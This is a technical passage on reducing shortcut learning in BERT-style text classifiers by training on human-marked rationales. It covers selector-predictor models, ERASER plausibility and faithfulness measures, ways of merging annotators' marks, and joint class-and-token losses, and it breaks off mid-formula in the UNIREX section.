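# Training text classifiers on human-marked evidence to reduce shortcut learning

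## Shortcut learning and rationales in text classification

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a film review as positive or negative, or a factual claim as supported or refuted. Current classifiers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neural network called an encoder, such as BERT, then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A small output layer converts the vectors into a probability for each class. Developers train the network on labelled examples, adjusting its parameters until the correct classes get high probabilities.

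This procedure rewards the classifier for predicting the right label, however it does so. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, give the example of a negative review which mentions that a film "received a lukewarm response on review sites" and then calls it a "disappointing and overlong film". Only the second phrase is the reviewer's own judgement. The first reports what other people thought, and a reviewer can still enjoy a film that others didn't. But phrases like the first appear mostly in negative reviews, so a classifier that relies on them will usually be right.

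Such a phrase is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that people would not accept as a reason for it. What people would accept is a matter of judgement, and it is debatable here because one could argue that a reviewer who mentions the cool reception is already hinting at a verdict. Whether the phrase counts as a shortcut depends on what the people who set the task want the label to be based on, which can't be determined from word counts.

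*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses two clearer cases. In one, a model grades solutions to maths problems, and the shortcut is a remark at the end of the input, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, a model tells attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the shortcut is the person's gender.

### Why ordinary training picks shortcuts up

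Standard training minimises the average error over all the training examples. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out that this average cannot distinguish a robust feature from a spurious one, because any correlation in the training data helps to lower it. They identify three ways a shortcut can arise. The label may generate the cue, as when a site pastes the star rating into the review text. A hidden common cause may produce both the label and the cue. The lukewarm phrase probably belongs here, since a weak film causes both the cool reception and this reviewer's dislike. Finally, the way the data are collected may pair the label with the cue, for instance if somebody gathers negative reviews mainly from horror films.

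To measure how much shortcuts hurt performance, they built each kind into three datasets and reversed it in the test data, so that a cue for one class now accompanied another. They compared ordinary training with a method that penalises reliance on cues whose strength varies between parts of the training data. Ordinary training scored 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points higher than this method while the shortcut still held, but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower once it was reversed. A complete reversal is harsher than most of what a deployed classifier will meet, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

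The usual way of testing a classifier doesn't reveal shortcut learning. Developers split one dataset at random, train on 80 percent of it and test on the rest. According to *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, the shortcut is then equally present in both parts, so a classifier that relies on it still scores well.

But a model doesn't necessarily use every suspicious correlation in a dataset as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* using MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They collected ten surface patterns that correlate with a label, such as negation in the second sentence or heavy word overlap between the two. They edited out each pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. BERT depended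 on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model with more pretraining, depended on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model depended on it.

The same test had a different result on film-review sentiment. Thirteen word features correlated strongly with the label and occurred often enough to test, but BERT didn't depend on any of them as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, reasoning that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. They tested only single words, on one architecture with one random seed, so the result doesn't show how common cues of the lukewarm-response kind are. It does show that correlation with the label doesn't distinguish shortcuts from evidence, since evidence correlates with the label too.

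### Rationales, masks and the selector-predictor model

One response to shortcut learning is to make the classifier show which words it uses. Here, a rationale is the set of words or sentences in an input text that justifies its label. It is stored as a mask, a list with a 1 for each token in the rationale and a 0 for every other token. For the words "a disappointing and overlong film which", the mask 0 1 1 1 1 0 selects the reviewer's judgement, "disappointing and overlong film". Multiplying the text by the mask, position by position, keeps the selected tokens and blanks out the others.

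Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model that learns such masks without being given any. They wanted short rationales that, on their own, lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. The model has two parts, which they called the generator and encoder and which later work mostly calls the selector and predictor. The selector computes each token's probability of belonging to the rationale and draws a mask from these probabilities. The predictor receives only the selected tokens and outputs the class. Both parts learn together from the class labels.

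In the version that Yue and colleagues write out, with *x* for the text, *y* for the correct class and *m* for a mask over *n* tokens, training minimises the following loss, averaged over examples and sampled masks:

loss = −log q(y | m ⊙ x) + λ₁ · |(m₁ + … + mₙ)/n − α| + λ₂ · (|m₂ − m₁| + … + |mₙ − mₙ₋₁|)

The symbol ⊙ is the position-by-position product, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class. The first term shrinks as q grows. The second keeps the selected share of the text near a preset level α, which Yue and colleagues set to a tenth for film reviews. The third counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1. The masks 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 both select three tokens, but the first switches twice and the second five times, so the penalty is smaller for an unbroken phrase than for scattered words. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. Drawing a mask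 is a discrete step, and ordinary gradients cannot pass through it, so Lei and colleagues estimated the gradient from sampled masks, while Yue and colleagues used a smooth approximation to the draw.

### Why the loss cannot tell evidence from a shortcut

The first term in that formula measures how well the selection predicts the label, and the penalties depend on the selection's length and shape. No term measures whether a person would accept the selection as a reason. "Received a lukewarm response" is short, unbroken and predictive, and the selector in Yue and colleagues' example, trained only on class labels, picked it along with the reviewer's actual judgement.

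*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes the argument precise with a toy example in which a text has three binary features and a binary label.

- The first feature is the true cause. It is 1 half of the time, and the label agrees with it with probability 0.9.
- The second is a consequence of the label and agrees with it with probability 0.9.
- The third has no direct link to the label. It copies the other two features when they agree, and is a coin flip when they differ.

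The third feature predicts the label exactly as well as the other two, although it looks weaker. Given a label of 1, the other two features are both 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they differ with probability 0.18. The third feature is therefore 1 with probability 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90. A selector that can keep only one of the three gets the same loss whichever it keeps, and more data from the same source will not change this.

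Beer reviews are a real example of data that allows shortcuts. Reviewers rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately, but the ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model can predict the smell score quite well from a sentence about the palate. Lei and colleagues reported that 96.3 percent of the words their model selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. But as Chang and colleagues note, earlier work had trained on subsets of the reviews chosen to weaken the correlation between ratings. When they trained a model of the same design on the most strongly correlated reviews and let it select ten words, precision for appearance was 13.5 percent, though the model still predicted the class correctly about 75 percent of the time. The two set-ups also differ in network type, amount of data and whether the model predicts numerical ratings or two classes, so not all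 of the drop in precision is due to the correlation.

Chang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a set of film reviews by adding a comma or a full stop to the start of every sentence, choosing the mark so that it usually matched the review's label. The selector selected the planted punctuation in 78.24 percent of the test reviews.

### No gold rationales, some, or all

When a shortcut and the real evidence both predict the class labels, distinguishing them requires information beyond the labels. Chang and colleagues used data from several sources in which the strength of a shortcut varies. The alternative is to have human annotators mark the evidence. The text they mark is called a gold rationale and serves as the reference.

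The idea goes back to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which aimed to get more out of each expensive annotated example by having annotators highlight the phrases that justified its label. The highlights were meant to help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of a text's many features were responsible for its label. On film reviews, adding contrast examples made by deleting the highlighted phrases raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 percent.

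Yue and colleagues group later methods by how many training texts have gold rationales. If none do, the method is the selector-predictor model described above. If all do, a single model learns to predict the marked tokens and the class together. If only some do, commonly a quarter, the model trains first on those texts and then on the rest as if no marks existed. Yue and colleagues' own method belongs to this third group and looks for shortcuts in the marked texts.

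In the selector-predictor model, the predictor receives only the selected tokens. In the fully marked case, as Yue and colleagues formulate it, the predictor receives the whole text, and the rationale is a second output alongside the class.

### Measuring agreement with people

Most of this work uses the datasets and measures of *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven English datasets with gold rationales. The inputs range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to full clinical trial reports averaging 4,761. The other datasets include film reviews, fact-checking claims (FEVER) and reading-comprehension questions (BoolQ and MultiRC).

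Plausibility is the degree to which a model's rationale agrees with the human one. Exact match would be too strict a test, since one extra word rarely changes the meaning, so ERASER gives credit for overlap. Take the gold rationale to be the four words "disappointing and overlong film", and suppose that a model selects the five words "was a disappointing and overlong". Three words are shared. Counting words as tokens:

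| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the selected tokens that are gold | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
| Recall: share of the gold tokens that the model selected | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Token F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union: shared tokens over all tokens in either set | 3 / 6 | 0.50 |

ERASER also uses intersection over union to decide whether a selected span counts as a match. The overlap must be more than 0.5, so this selection would fall just short.

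These scores are only as reliable as the human marks. Many annotators stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so a model loses precision when it selects valid evidence they left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive marks for some of the test data. Annotators also disagree. On film reviews, individual annotators averaged an F1 of about 0.80 against the majority's marks.

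Against that background, here are the token F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, that Yue and colleagues measured for a plain BERT-based model of each kind:

| Dataset | No gold rationales | 25% of texts marked | All texts marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28.1 | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| MultiRC | 23.9 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| BoolQ | 19.7 | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| Clinical trials | 8.9 | 25.1 | 16.5 |
| FEVER | 25.4 | 40.7 | 68.9 |

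As expected, training on human marks brings the classifier's selections closer to those marks, but the effect varies by dataset. Using a quarter of the marks achieves most of the gain on MultiRC but little of it on film reviews. On clinical trials, the partly marked data did better than the fully marked data. Even with every text marked, the film-review score is less than half of what annotators reach.

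### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Faithfulness is a different property: how well a rationale reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. DeYoung and colleagues measure it by deleting text and running the classifier again. Let p(text) be the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(full text without the rationale)

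If the rationale contains what the model needs, the prediction should change little when the model sees only the rationale, so a low sufficiency score is good, even though the name suggests the opposite. If the model relied on the rationale, removing it should weaken the prediction, so a high comprehensiveness score is good.

A classifier might give the lukewarm review a 0.95 probability of being negative and offer "disappointing and overlong film" as its rationale. If deleting those four words lowers the probability to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and the phrase mattered to the prediction. If the probability falls only to 0.93, comprehensiveness is 0.02, and the prediction must have had enough support elsewhere, quite possibly from the lukewarm response. The rationale is equally plausible in both cases, with a token F1 of 1.0.

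The deletion test also has weaknesses. Text with passages deleted is unlike the text the model was trained on, and a review in which the same point appears twice will give a low comprehensiveness score even if the model uses both passages. DeYoung and colleagues consider how to measure faithfulness an open question.

Their results show that token scores can agree better with human marks yet be a poorer guide to what moved the prediction. For each dataset, they took one trained classifier and scored its tokens in several ways, including attention, the weights with which the network combines its token vectors, and LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the changes. Attention agreed better with the human marks on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, attention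 scored 0.417 for agreement (the area under the precision-recall curve) and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187.

A rationale can also be faithful without being a sensible reason for the label. A selector-predictor model is faithful in one sense, because its predictor receives only the rationale. If the selector picks punctuation planted in a film review, the rationale accurately shows what the predictor received, even though punctuation is an absurd reason for disliking a film. Chang and colleagues make this point about spurious rationales in general.

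Joint training on gold rationales carries the opposite risk. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) caution that F1 against human rationales measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. This caution applies especially when the class prediction draws on the whole text. Such a model can learn to mark "disappointing and overlong film" exactly as an annotator would but still base its label on the lukewarm response.

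## How highlighted text becomes token labels

Annotators drag a cursor over the words that convinced them, and software converts the highlighted text into a mask of zeros and ones. Several choices in this process affect which words a model learns to treat as evidence. For example, a negative film review might contain the sentence "Critics were lukewarm, and the film is dull and overlong." The remark about critics is a likely shortcut, and the rest is the reviewer's own judgement. A first annotator highlights "dull and overlong".

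### Instructions and units

What annotators highlight depends on their instructions. Zaidan and colleagues asked them to highlight words and phrases that indicate whether someone should see a film. They wanted enough highlights to support the label convincingly, but not every possible one. Annotators could skim plot summaries and didn't need to reread a paragraph to find more.

This left much to each annotator's judgment. Four annotators' individual averages ranged from 5.0 to 11.4 highlights per review. They seem to have disagreed more about how much to highlight than about what counts as evidence. Of the least thorough annotator's highlights, 91 percent overlapped with someone else's, and even for the most thorough annotator, 76 percent did. This standard is generous, since any shared text counted as an overlap.

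Annotators can instead be asked to mark all the evidence in a text. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) surveyed datasets of human-marked rationales in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* and found very few projects that explicitly ask for this. DeYoung and colleagues counted 7.45 percent of tokens as rationale in film reviews with ordinary marks, and 19.10 percent in 50 reviews with exhaustive marks. The annotators who marked exhaustively chose more passages per review (about 12 instead of 8) and longer ones (13 tokens instead of 7). The two sets had different annotators and different reviews, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

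The labels also depend on whether annotators highlight whole sentences or single words. If they mark whole sentences, every word of the example gets a 1, including "lukewarm", so the labels can't separate a shortcut from evidence in the same sentence. Highlighting single words avoids this problem but loses context. An annotator who highlights only "dull" in "never dull" has marked a word that suggests the opposite of what the phrase means.

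Word-level marks can also attach a label to the name of a group. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected marked posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. "White" was among the three content words that annotators highlighted most often in offensive posts. Mathew and colleagues warn that classifiers may flag a harmless post because it mentions a commonly attacked group, so a human mark on such a word could reinforce a shortcut.

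The datasets that recur in this field differ on all these points:

| Dataset | Task | Size | Unit | Share of tokens marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Is a film review positive or negative? | 2,000 reviews | Phrases | 9.4% |
| MultiRC | Is an answer to a question about a passage true? | 32,091 question-answer pairs | Sentences | 17.4% |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 110,190 claims | Sentences | 20.0% |
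| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 568,939 pairs | Words | 27.3% |
| HateXplain | Is a post hateful, offensive or normal? | 20,148 posts | Words and phrases | 19–23% |
| HateBRXplain | Is a Portuguese Instagram comment offensive? | about 7,000 comments | Words and phrases | – |

The first four shares come from DeYoung and colleagues and cover only training documents that contain evidence. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues report about 5.5 highlighted tokens per hateful or offensive post and an average post length of 23.4 tokens, which gives 23 percent. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) puts the share at 19 percent. Newer collections extend word-level marks to other languages. *X-MuTeST* (Koppula, Chirra and colleagues), for example, covers Hindi and Telugu as well as English.

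### From characters to subword tokens

A highlight is a range of characters. In the example, "dull and overlong" runs from character 40 to character 56. To get token labels, a developer compares this range with each token's range. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, counted a token as inside the rationale if the annotator had highlighted at least part of it, so a word still counts if the highlight stops one letter early.

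Their tokens were whole words, whereas current encoders often split a word into fragments. Suppose that a tokeniser, the program that cuts up the text, splits "lukewarm" into "luke" and "warm", and "overlong" into "over" and "long". If the annotator had released the cursor after "over", labelling the fragments directly would give "over" a 1 and "long" a 0. It is safer to label whole words first and then copy each label to the word's fragments. For the tokens

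Critics · were · luke · warm · , · and · the · film · is · dull · and · over · long · .

the first annotator's mask is then 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0.

The same highlight covers 3 of 12 tokens before the split (25 percent) and 4 of 14 after it (29 percent). Scores for models with different tokenisers are therefore not directly comparable, even if the models trained on the same highlights. Kamp and colleagues see no straightforward solution and report each model's token score relative to a baseline that gives every token the more common label.

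The token loss should exclude positions that have no highlight label, such as the padding that brings short texts up to a common length. Other texts are too long for the model. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the average film review in DeYoung and colleagues' data has 774. If the developer cuts off the end, any evidence there is lost, but the class label stays the same.

### Why missing marks become negative labels

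Training treats every 0 in a mask as "not evidence", whether the annotator considered the word and rejected it or had already marked enough evidence and stopped.

Suppose the token head, the output layer that predicts each token's label, gives "overlong" a probability *p* = 0.9 of belonging to the rationale. With the usual loss, the penalty is −log *p* = 0.11 if the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) = 2.30 if it is 0. Training therefore heavily penalises the head for finding real evidence that the annotator skipped. Over many reviews, the loss is lowest when the head's predictions match the annotators' habits. If they marked "overlong" in four out of ten similar places, the best probability is 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 then leaves the word out every time.

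The two film-review figures give a rough estimate of how much evidence is labeled 0. In a review of 774 tokens, ordinary annotation at 7.45 percent marks 58 tokens, and exhaustive annotation at 19.10 percent marks 148. If exhaustive annotators would have included everything that ordinary ones marked, about 90 tokens of real evidence per review are labeled 0, compared with 58 tokens labeled 1.

This is awkward for a method meant to weaken shortcuts. The first annotator's mask has a 0 for "lukewarm" and for any valid criticism the annotator did not highlight, so the labels train the token head to give both low scores.

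Zaidan and Eisner dealt with the problem by training a second model, alongside the classifier, to predict the highlights from how strongly each word supports the class and from the annotator's habits, such as how long their highlights tend to be. An unmarked word could still count as important, because the annotator's habits might explain why it was not highlighted. They found it useful to fit these habits separately for each annotator. They also suspected that annotators mark most of the evidence when there is little of it, but only the strongest when there is plenty. If so, the reviews with the most evidence also have the most false zeros.

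### Classes without a rationale

Some classes have no evidence to highlight. HateXplain's annotators marked the words that make a post hateful or offensive, and a normal post has no such words. Normal posts make up 7,814 of the 19,229 posts on whose class at least two of three annotators agreed. To train attention weights, Mathew and colleagues gave every token in a normal post the same target weight, one divided by the number of tokens in the post.

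With a token head, the developer can either label all the tokens in normal posts 0 or leave these posts out of the token loss. If the developer leaves them out, the head learns only from hateful and offensive posts, and may mark a slur even where members of the group use it among themselves. Labeling the tokens 0 gives the head normal posts to contrast with the hateful and offensive ones, but it also ties the token labels closely to the class, since any token labeled 1 then rules out "normal".

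e-SNLI has a similar tie. DeYoung and colleagues describe its rules: annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, and at least one word in each if the two contradicted each other. For neutral pairs they could mark only the second sentence. A token head can exploit this by working out the class first, by whatever cue, and placing its marks to suit. Good token scores on such data are therefore weaker evidence that the model found its answer in the marked words.

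FEVER originally had a third class for claims with too little information to decide. DeYoung and colleagues removed it, so a model trained on their version gets no examples of claims without evidence.

### Merging several annotators

Suppose two more people mark the example sentence. The second highlights "film is dull and overlong", and the third highlights "lukewarm" and "dull". There are four common ways to combine the three sets of marks. Intersection keeps the words that everyone marked, majority vote keeps those that at least two people marked, and union keeps those that anyone marked. Averaging gives each word a soft label, the share of annotators who marked it, instead of a 0 or a 1.

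| Word | Annotators who marked it | Intersection | Majority | Union | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lukewarm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| film | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| dull | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| and (before "overlong") | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| overlong | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| all other tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Union labels the probable shortcut as evidence because a single annotator marked it. Intersection leaves the shortcut out but also discards "overlong", which is a good reason. The intersection can even be empty when three people mark different parts of a text, as Tsukamoto and Li (2026) point out in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*.

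The better choice depends on why annotators differ. If they stop marking at different points, union helps fill the gaps. Ordinary marks on film reviews covered roughly 40 percent as much text as exhaustive ones. If three annotators each caught 40 percent of the evidence independently, union would recover 78 percent of it, intersection 6 percent, and majority vote 35 percent, which is less than a single annotator would catch. Real annotators all tend to notice the strongest phrases, so their marks aren't independent and the three methods probably differ less than this. Union also combines the annotators' mistakes. If each annotator wrongly marks 5 percent of the words that aren't evidence, about 14 percent of those words end up in the merged mask.

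If annotators disagree about what counts as a reason, a majority vote imposes one view. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a study in which demographic groups differed systematically in what they marked, and they advise caution in treating any set of marks as the gold standard.

Averages preserve disagreement between annotators but need a suitable loss. Attention weights sum to one, so Mathew and colleagues passed the averages through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. On the 12 word-level tokens of the example, a plain softmax gives "dull" a weight of 0.16 and each unmarked token 0.06. To increase this contrast, they divided the averages by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. With a temperature of 0.2, "dull" gets 0.66, "overlong" 0.12, "lukewarm" 0.02 and each unmarked token 0.004. The temperature controls how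 much a minority opinion counts, and Mathew and colleagues tuned it on validation data.

### How much annotators disagree

Agreement between annotators varies a good deal by task. DeYoung and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They found 0.85 for FEVER, 0.74 for e-SNLI, 0.73 for MultiRC and 0.71 for film reviews, though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

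Agreement is harder to reach on hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures it with Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale, and reports 0.42 for HateXplain's class labels and 0.49 for its rationales. Mathew and colleagues had earlier put label agreement at 0.46. On HateBRXplain, where two experts marked each comment, agreement is 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales.

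Annotators who disagree about a post's class can also mark different words as evidence. Of three people who annotated a HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration, two called it hateful and one called it offensive. All three marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only the person who chose "offensive" marked "idiot". The intersection of their marks contains four words, the majority mask contains six, and the union contains nine. The union therefore combines reasons for two different labels, although the post has only one label in training.

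Mathew and colleagues collected highlights only after a majority had judged a post hateful or offensive. They could not always get the original labellers to do the highlighting, so some highlights come from people justifying someone else's decision.

A post's label may also be wrong, in which case the rationale supports the wrong answer. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a model's prediction differed from the HateXplain label, and judged 335 problematic. They reviewed only these disagreements, so the dataset's overall error rate can't be inferred from this figure.

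### What merging does to training

Tsukamoto and Li compared methods of merging the marks. They trained BERT on HateXplain to predict classes and rationales together, keeping the class labels fixed and changing only the merging method. They also tried their own method, SampleOneAgg, which randomly picks the intersection, majority or union mask for a post each time training reaches that post.

| Merging method | Class accuracy | Token F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
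|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 69.7% | 0.448 | 0.664 |
| Intersection | 68.5% | 0.531 | 0.820 |
| Majority | 68.4% | 0.562 | 0.859 |
| Union | 67.6% | 0.579 | 0.873 |
| SampleOneAgg | 69.0% | 0.569 | 0.872 |

The choice had little effect on accuracy. Results differed by at most 2.1 percentage points on 1,924 test posts, where chance alone can easily move a result by one point, and each method was trained only once. Agreement with the human marks varied more. It was highest for union, probably in part because Tsukamoto and Li scored the models against all three annotators' marks, so words that only one person marked could still count.

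SampleOneAgg is similar to averaging the annotators' marks. With three annotators, a word marked by all of them is in all three candidate masks, a word marked by two is in two, and a word marked by one is in one. Over many rounds, a word's average label is 1, 2/3 or 1/3, the same as its soft label. With the same token-by-token loss, the two methods would have the same expected loss. The wide gap between them in the table therefore probably comes from how the averaged labels entered the loss, or from the randomness of sampling over only five rounds of training, and not from extra information in the sampled masks.

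Muscato and colleagues' results also suggest that the loss matters. They trained BERT models to match their attention to the human marks. On HateXplain, soft token labels gave a token F1 of 0.681 under one loss and 0.474 under another, while the majority mask gave 0.651. On HateBRXplain, the soft versions scored 0.655 and 0.322, both below the majority mask's 0.745. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer labels generally work better, but these figures support that only for some losses and datasets. Their soft versions also used soft class labels, and they ran everything with one random seed.

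They also included masks made of randomly sampled tokens. On HateXplain, these lowered accuracy from 69.6 to 65.9 percent but left token F1 almost unchanged at 0.635. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agree more, accuracy was 90.4 percent with either mask, but random sampling reduced token F1 from 0.745 to 0.535. So a mask can clearly change which words a model selects without changing its accuracy. Kamp and colleagues compared only union and intersection on HateXplain, and mostly saw larger gains with union.

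## Training one model to classify and to select evidence

Once each training text has both a class label and a mask, a developer can train one network to predict both. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe this as multi-task learning, in which two models train at the same time and share most of their parameters. One predicts the class, and the other predicts whether each token belongs to the rationale. Other methods have no separate output for predicting rationale tokens and apply the token labels elsewhere, for instance to the attention weights.

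### A shared encoder with two heads

The network processes a text in three steps.

1. The encoder turns the text's *n* tokens into *n* vectors. BERT and similar encoders also put a special marker in front of the text, and developers use the marker's vector as a summary of the whole.
2. The class head, a single layer of weights, converts the summary vector into a probability for each class.
3. The token head applies another layer of weights to each token's vector separately. The result is the probability that the token belongs to the rationale.

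BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. A token head that outputs one probability needs only 769 parameters, one weight per number plus a constant. These are far too few to learn what counts as evidence, so the network has to store nearly everything it learns from the marks in the encoder, which the class head also uses. This sharing is the main reason to hope that the marks will affect classification at all.

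*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) applies this design to tweets with images. Its main goal is to produce rationales, and class prediction is an auxiliary task that keeps them relevant to the label. For someone trying to weaken a shortcut, classification is the main task and selecting rationales is the auxiliary one.

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the class head gives to the correct class *y* of a text *x*. Let mᵢ be the gold label of token *i*, either 1 or 0, and pᵢ the token head's probability for that token. Training minimises the total loss:

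class loss = −log q(y | x)

token loss = −(1/n) · Σ [ mᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ) ]

total loss = class loss + λ · token loss

The sum runs over all the tokens. Only the first term in the brackets counts for a marked token, because 1 − mᵢ is 0, and only the second counts for an unmarked token, because mᵢ is 0. λ sets how much the marks matter, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary classifier.

Yue and colleagues print only the first term of the token loss, as do Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) in *UNIREX*, a framework for training classifiers that output rationales. Both call the loss binary cross-entropy, which normally has both terms, so they are probably abbreviating. But a token head trained with the formula as printed would be useless, because unmarked tokens would add nothing to the loss and the head could reach a loss of zero by giving every token a probability of 1.

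Published formulas also differ in whether they average or sum the token loss over the text. For a 512-token review, the sum is 512 times the mean, so a λ that gives the marks little influence in one program can make them dominant in another.

### What the token loss adds

Take the tokens "dull plot , lukewarm reviews elsewhere" from a negative review in which an annotator marked "dull plot". Suppose that, partway through training, the class head gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. The token head's probabilities are in the third column:

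| Token | Gold label | Probability | Loss | Slope (pᵢ − mᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.1 |
| plot | 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.4 |
| , | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| lukewarm | 0 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.7 |
| reviews | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| elsewhere | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The six losses add up to 2.72, so the token loss is 2.72 / 6 = 0.45. The class loss is −log 0.95 = 0.05, so an ordinary classifier would learn almost nothing more from this review, whether it got the class right from "dull plot" or from "lukewarm".

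The slope shows how strongly training changes each token's score, the number that the head converts into a probability. A positive slope means training lowers the score. "Lukewarm" has the steepest slope and accounts for 44 percent of the token loss. With λ = 1, its slope in the total loss is 0.7 / 6 = 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 for the score of the correct class. "Lukewarm" would have no slope in the one-term version of the loss, so the term missing from the printed formulas is what lowers the score of this shortcut word.

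Training here lowers the token head's score for "lukewarm" but doesn't directly lower the word's influence on the predicted class. A vector of 768 numbers can encode both that a word is outside the rationale and that it suggests a negative review, and the class head can still use the second fact.

### Whole text or selected tokens only

A pipeline prevents this because its predictor receives only the tokens that its selector has chosen, as in Lei and colleagues' model. Hartmann and Sonntag call this design "explain and predict". Developers train the selector on human marks, and it must produce its own marks at test time. In the parallel design, the class head needs no marks at test time, so a developer can remove the token head after training.

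*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls the pipeline's advantage "certification of exclusion". If the selector leaves a token such as "lukewarm" out of the rationale, that token cannot contribute to the predictor's output. The parallel design does not guarantee this.

The pipeline's guarantee is limited because the selector receives the whole text, so excluded words can still determine the output by affecting the selection. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a contrived selector that first classifies the full review by any means, including shortcuts. It then selects the first word if the review is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count the words to get the class. A less obvious version selects the three most positive or most negative words, depending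 on the class it has already computed, and those rationales would look sensible.

A flexible selector could learn such a code without anyone designing it. Zheng and colleagues found real selectors hard to understand, though they did not show that these selectors learn such codes. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms and kept the cases where the predicted class stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 33.5 percent of these cases for one model and 22.6 percent for another. In the less stable model, over 70 percent of the changes involved words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who had studied ten of the model's decisions did only about as well as chance at matching rationales to sentences.

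Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can even create a shortcut where the data have none. Suppose it happens to select full stops slightly more often in positive reviews. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which rewards the selector for choosing more of them. To test this, they trained a selector to pick about 10 percent of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training reviews. The fragments contained little real evidence, since a predictor trained on full texts got only about 58 percent accuracy from them. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may simply have memorised the training fragments. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit its training data from nearly worthless selections, but it is weaker evidence that the selector and predictor reinforce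 a shortcut.

Gold rationales discourage such codes, because a selector that picks full stops or opening words has a high token loss. But selectors trained on these human marks still disagree with them often enough that a subtle code remains possible.

Chan and colleagues note two further drawbacks of pipelines. First, the rationale is sufficient for the prediction by construction, but it may not be comprehensive, because the unselected text may support the class just as well. Second, pipelines tend to classify less accurately, because the predictor receives only a small part of the text and the two parts of the pipeline are hard to train together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) avoids the difficulty of joint training by training the two parts separately.

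### Making the class depend on the selected words

Chan and colleagues tried to get some of the pipeline's benefit while leaving the classifier the whole text. UNIREX adds two losses to the joint loss, based on the deletion tests for faithfulness. The comprehensiveness loss compares the class loss on the full text with the class loss after deleting the selected tokens:

comprehensiveness loss = max(class loss on full text − class loss without the selected tokens, −c) + c

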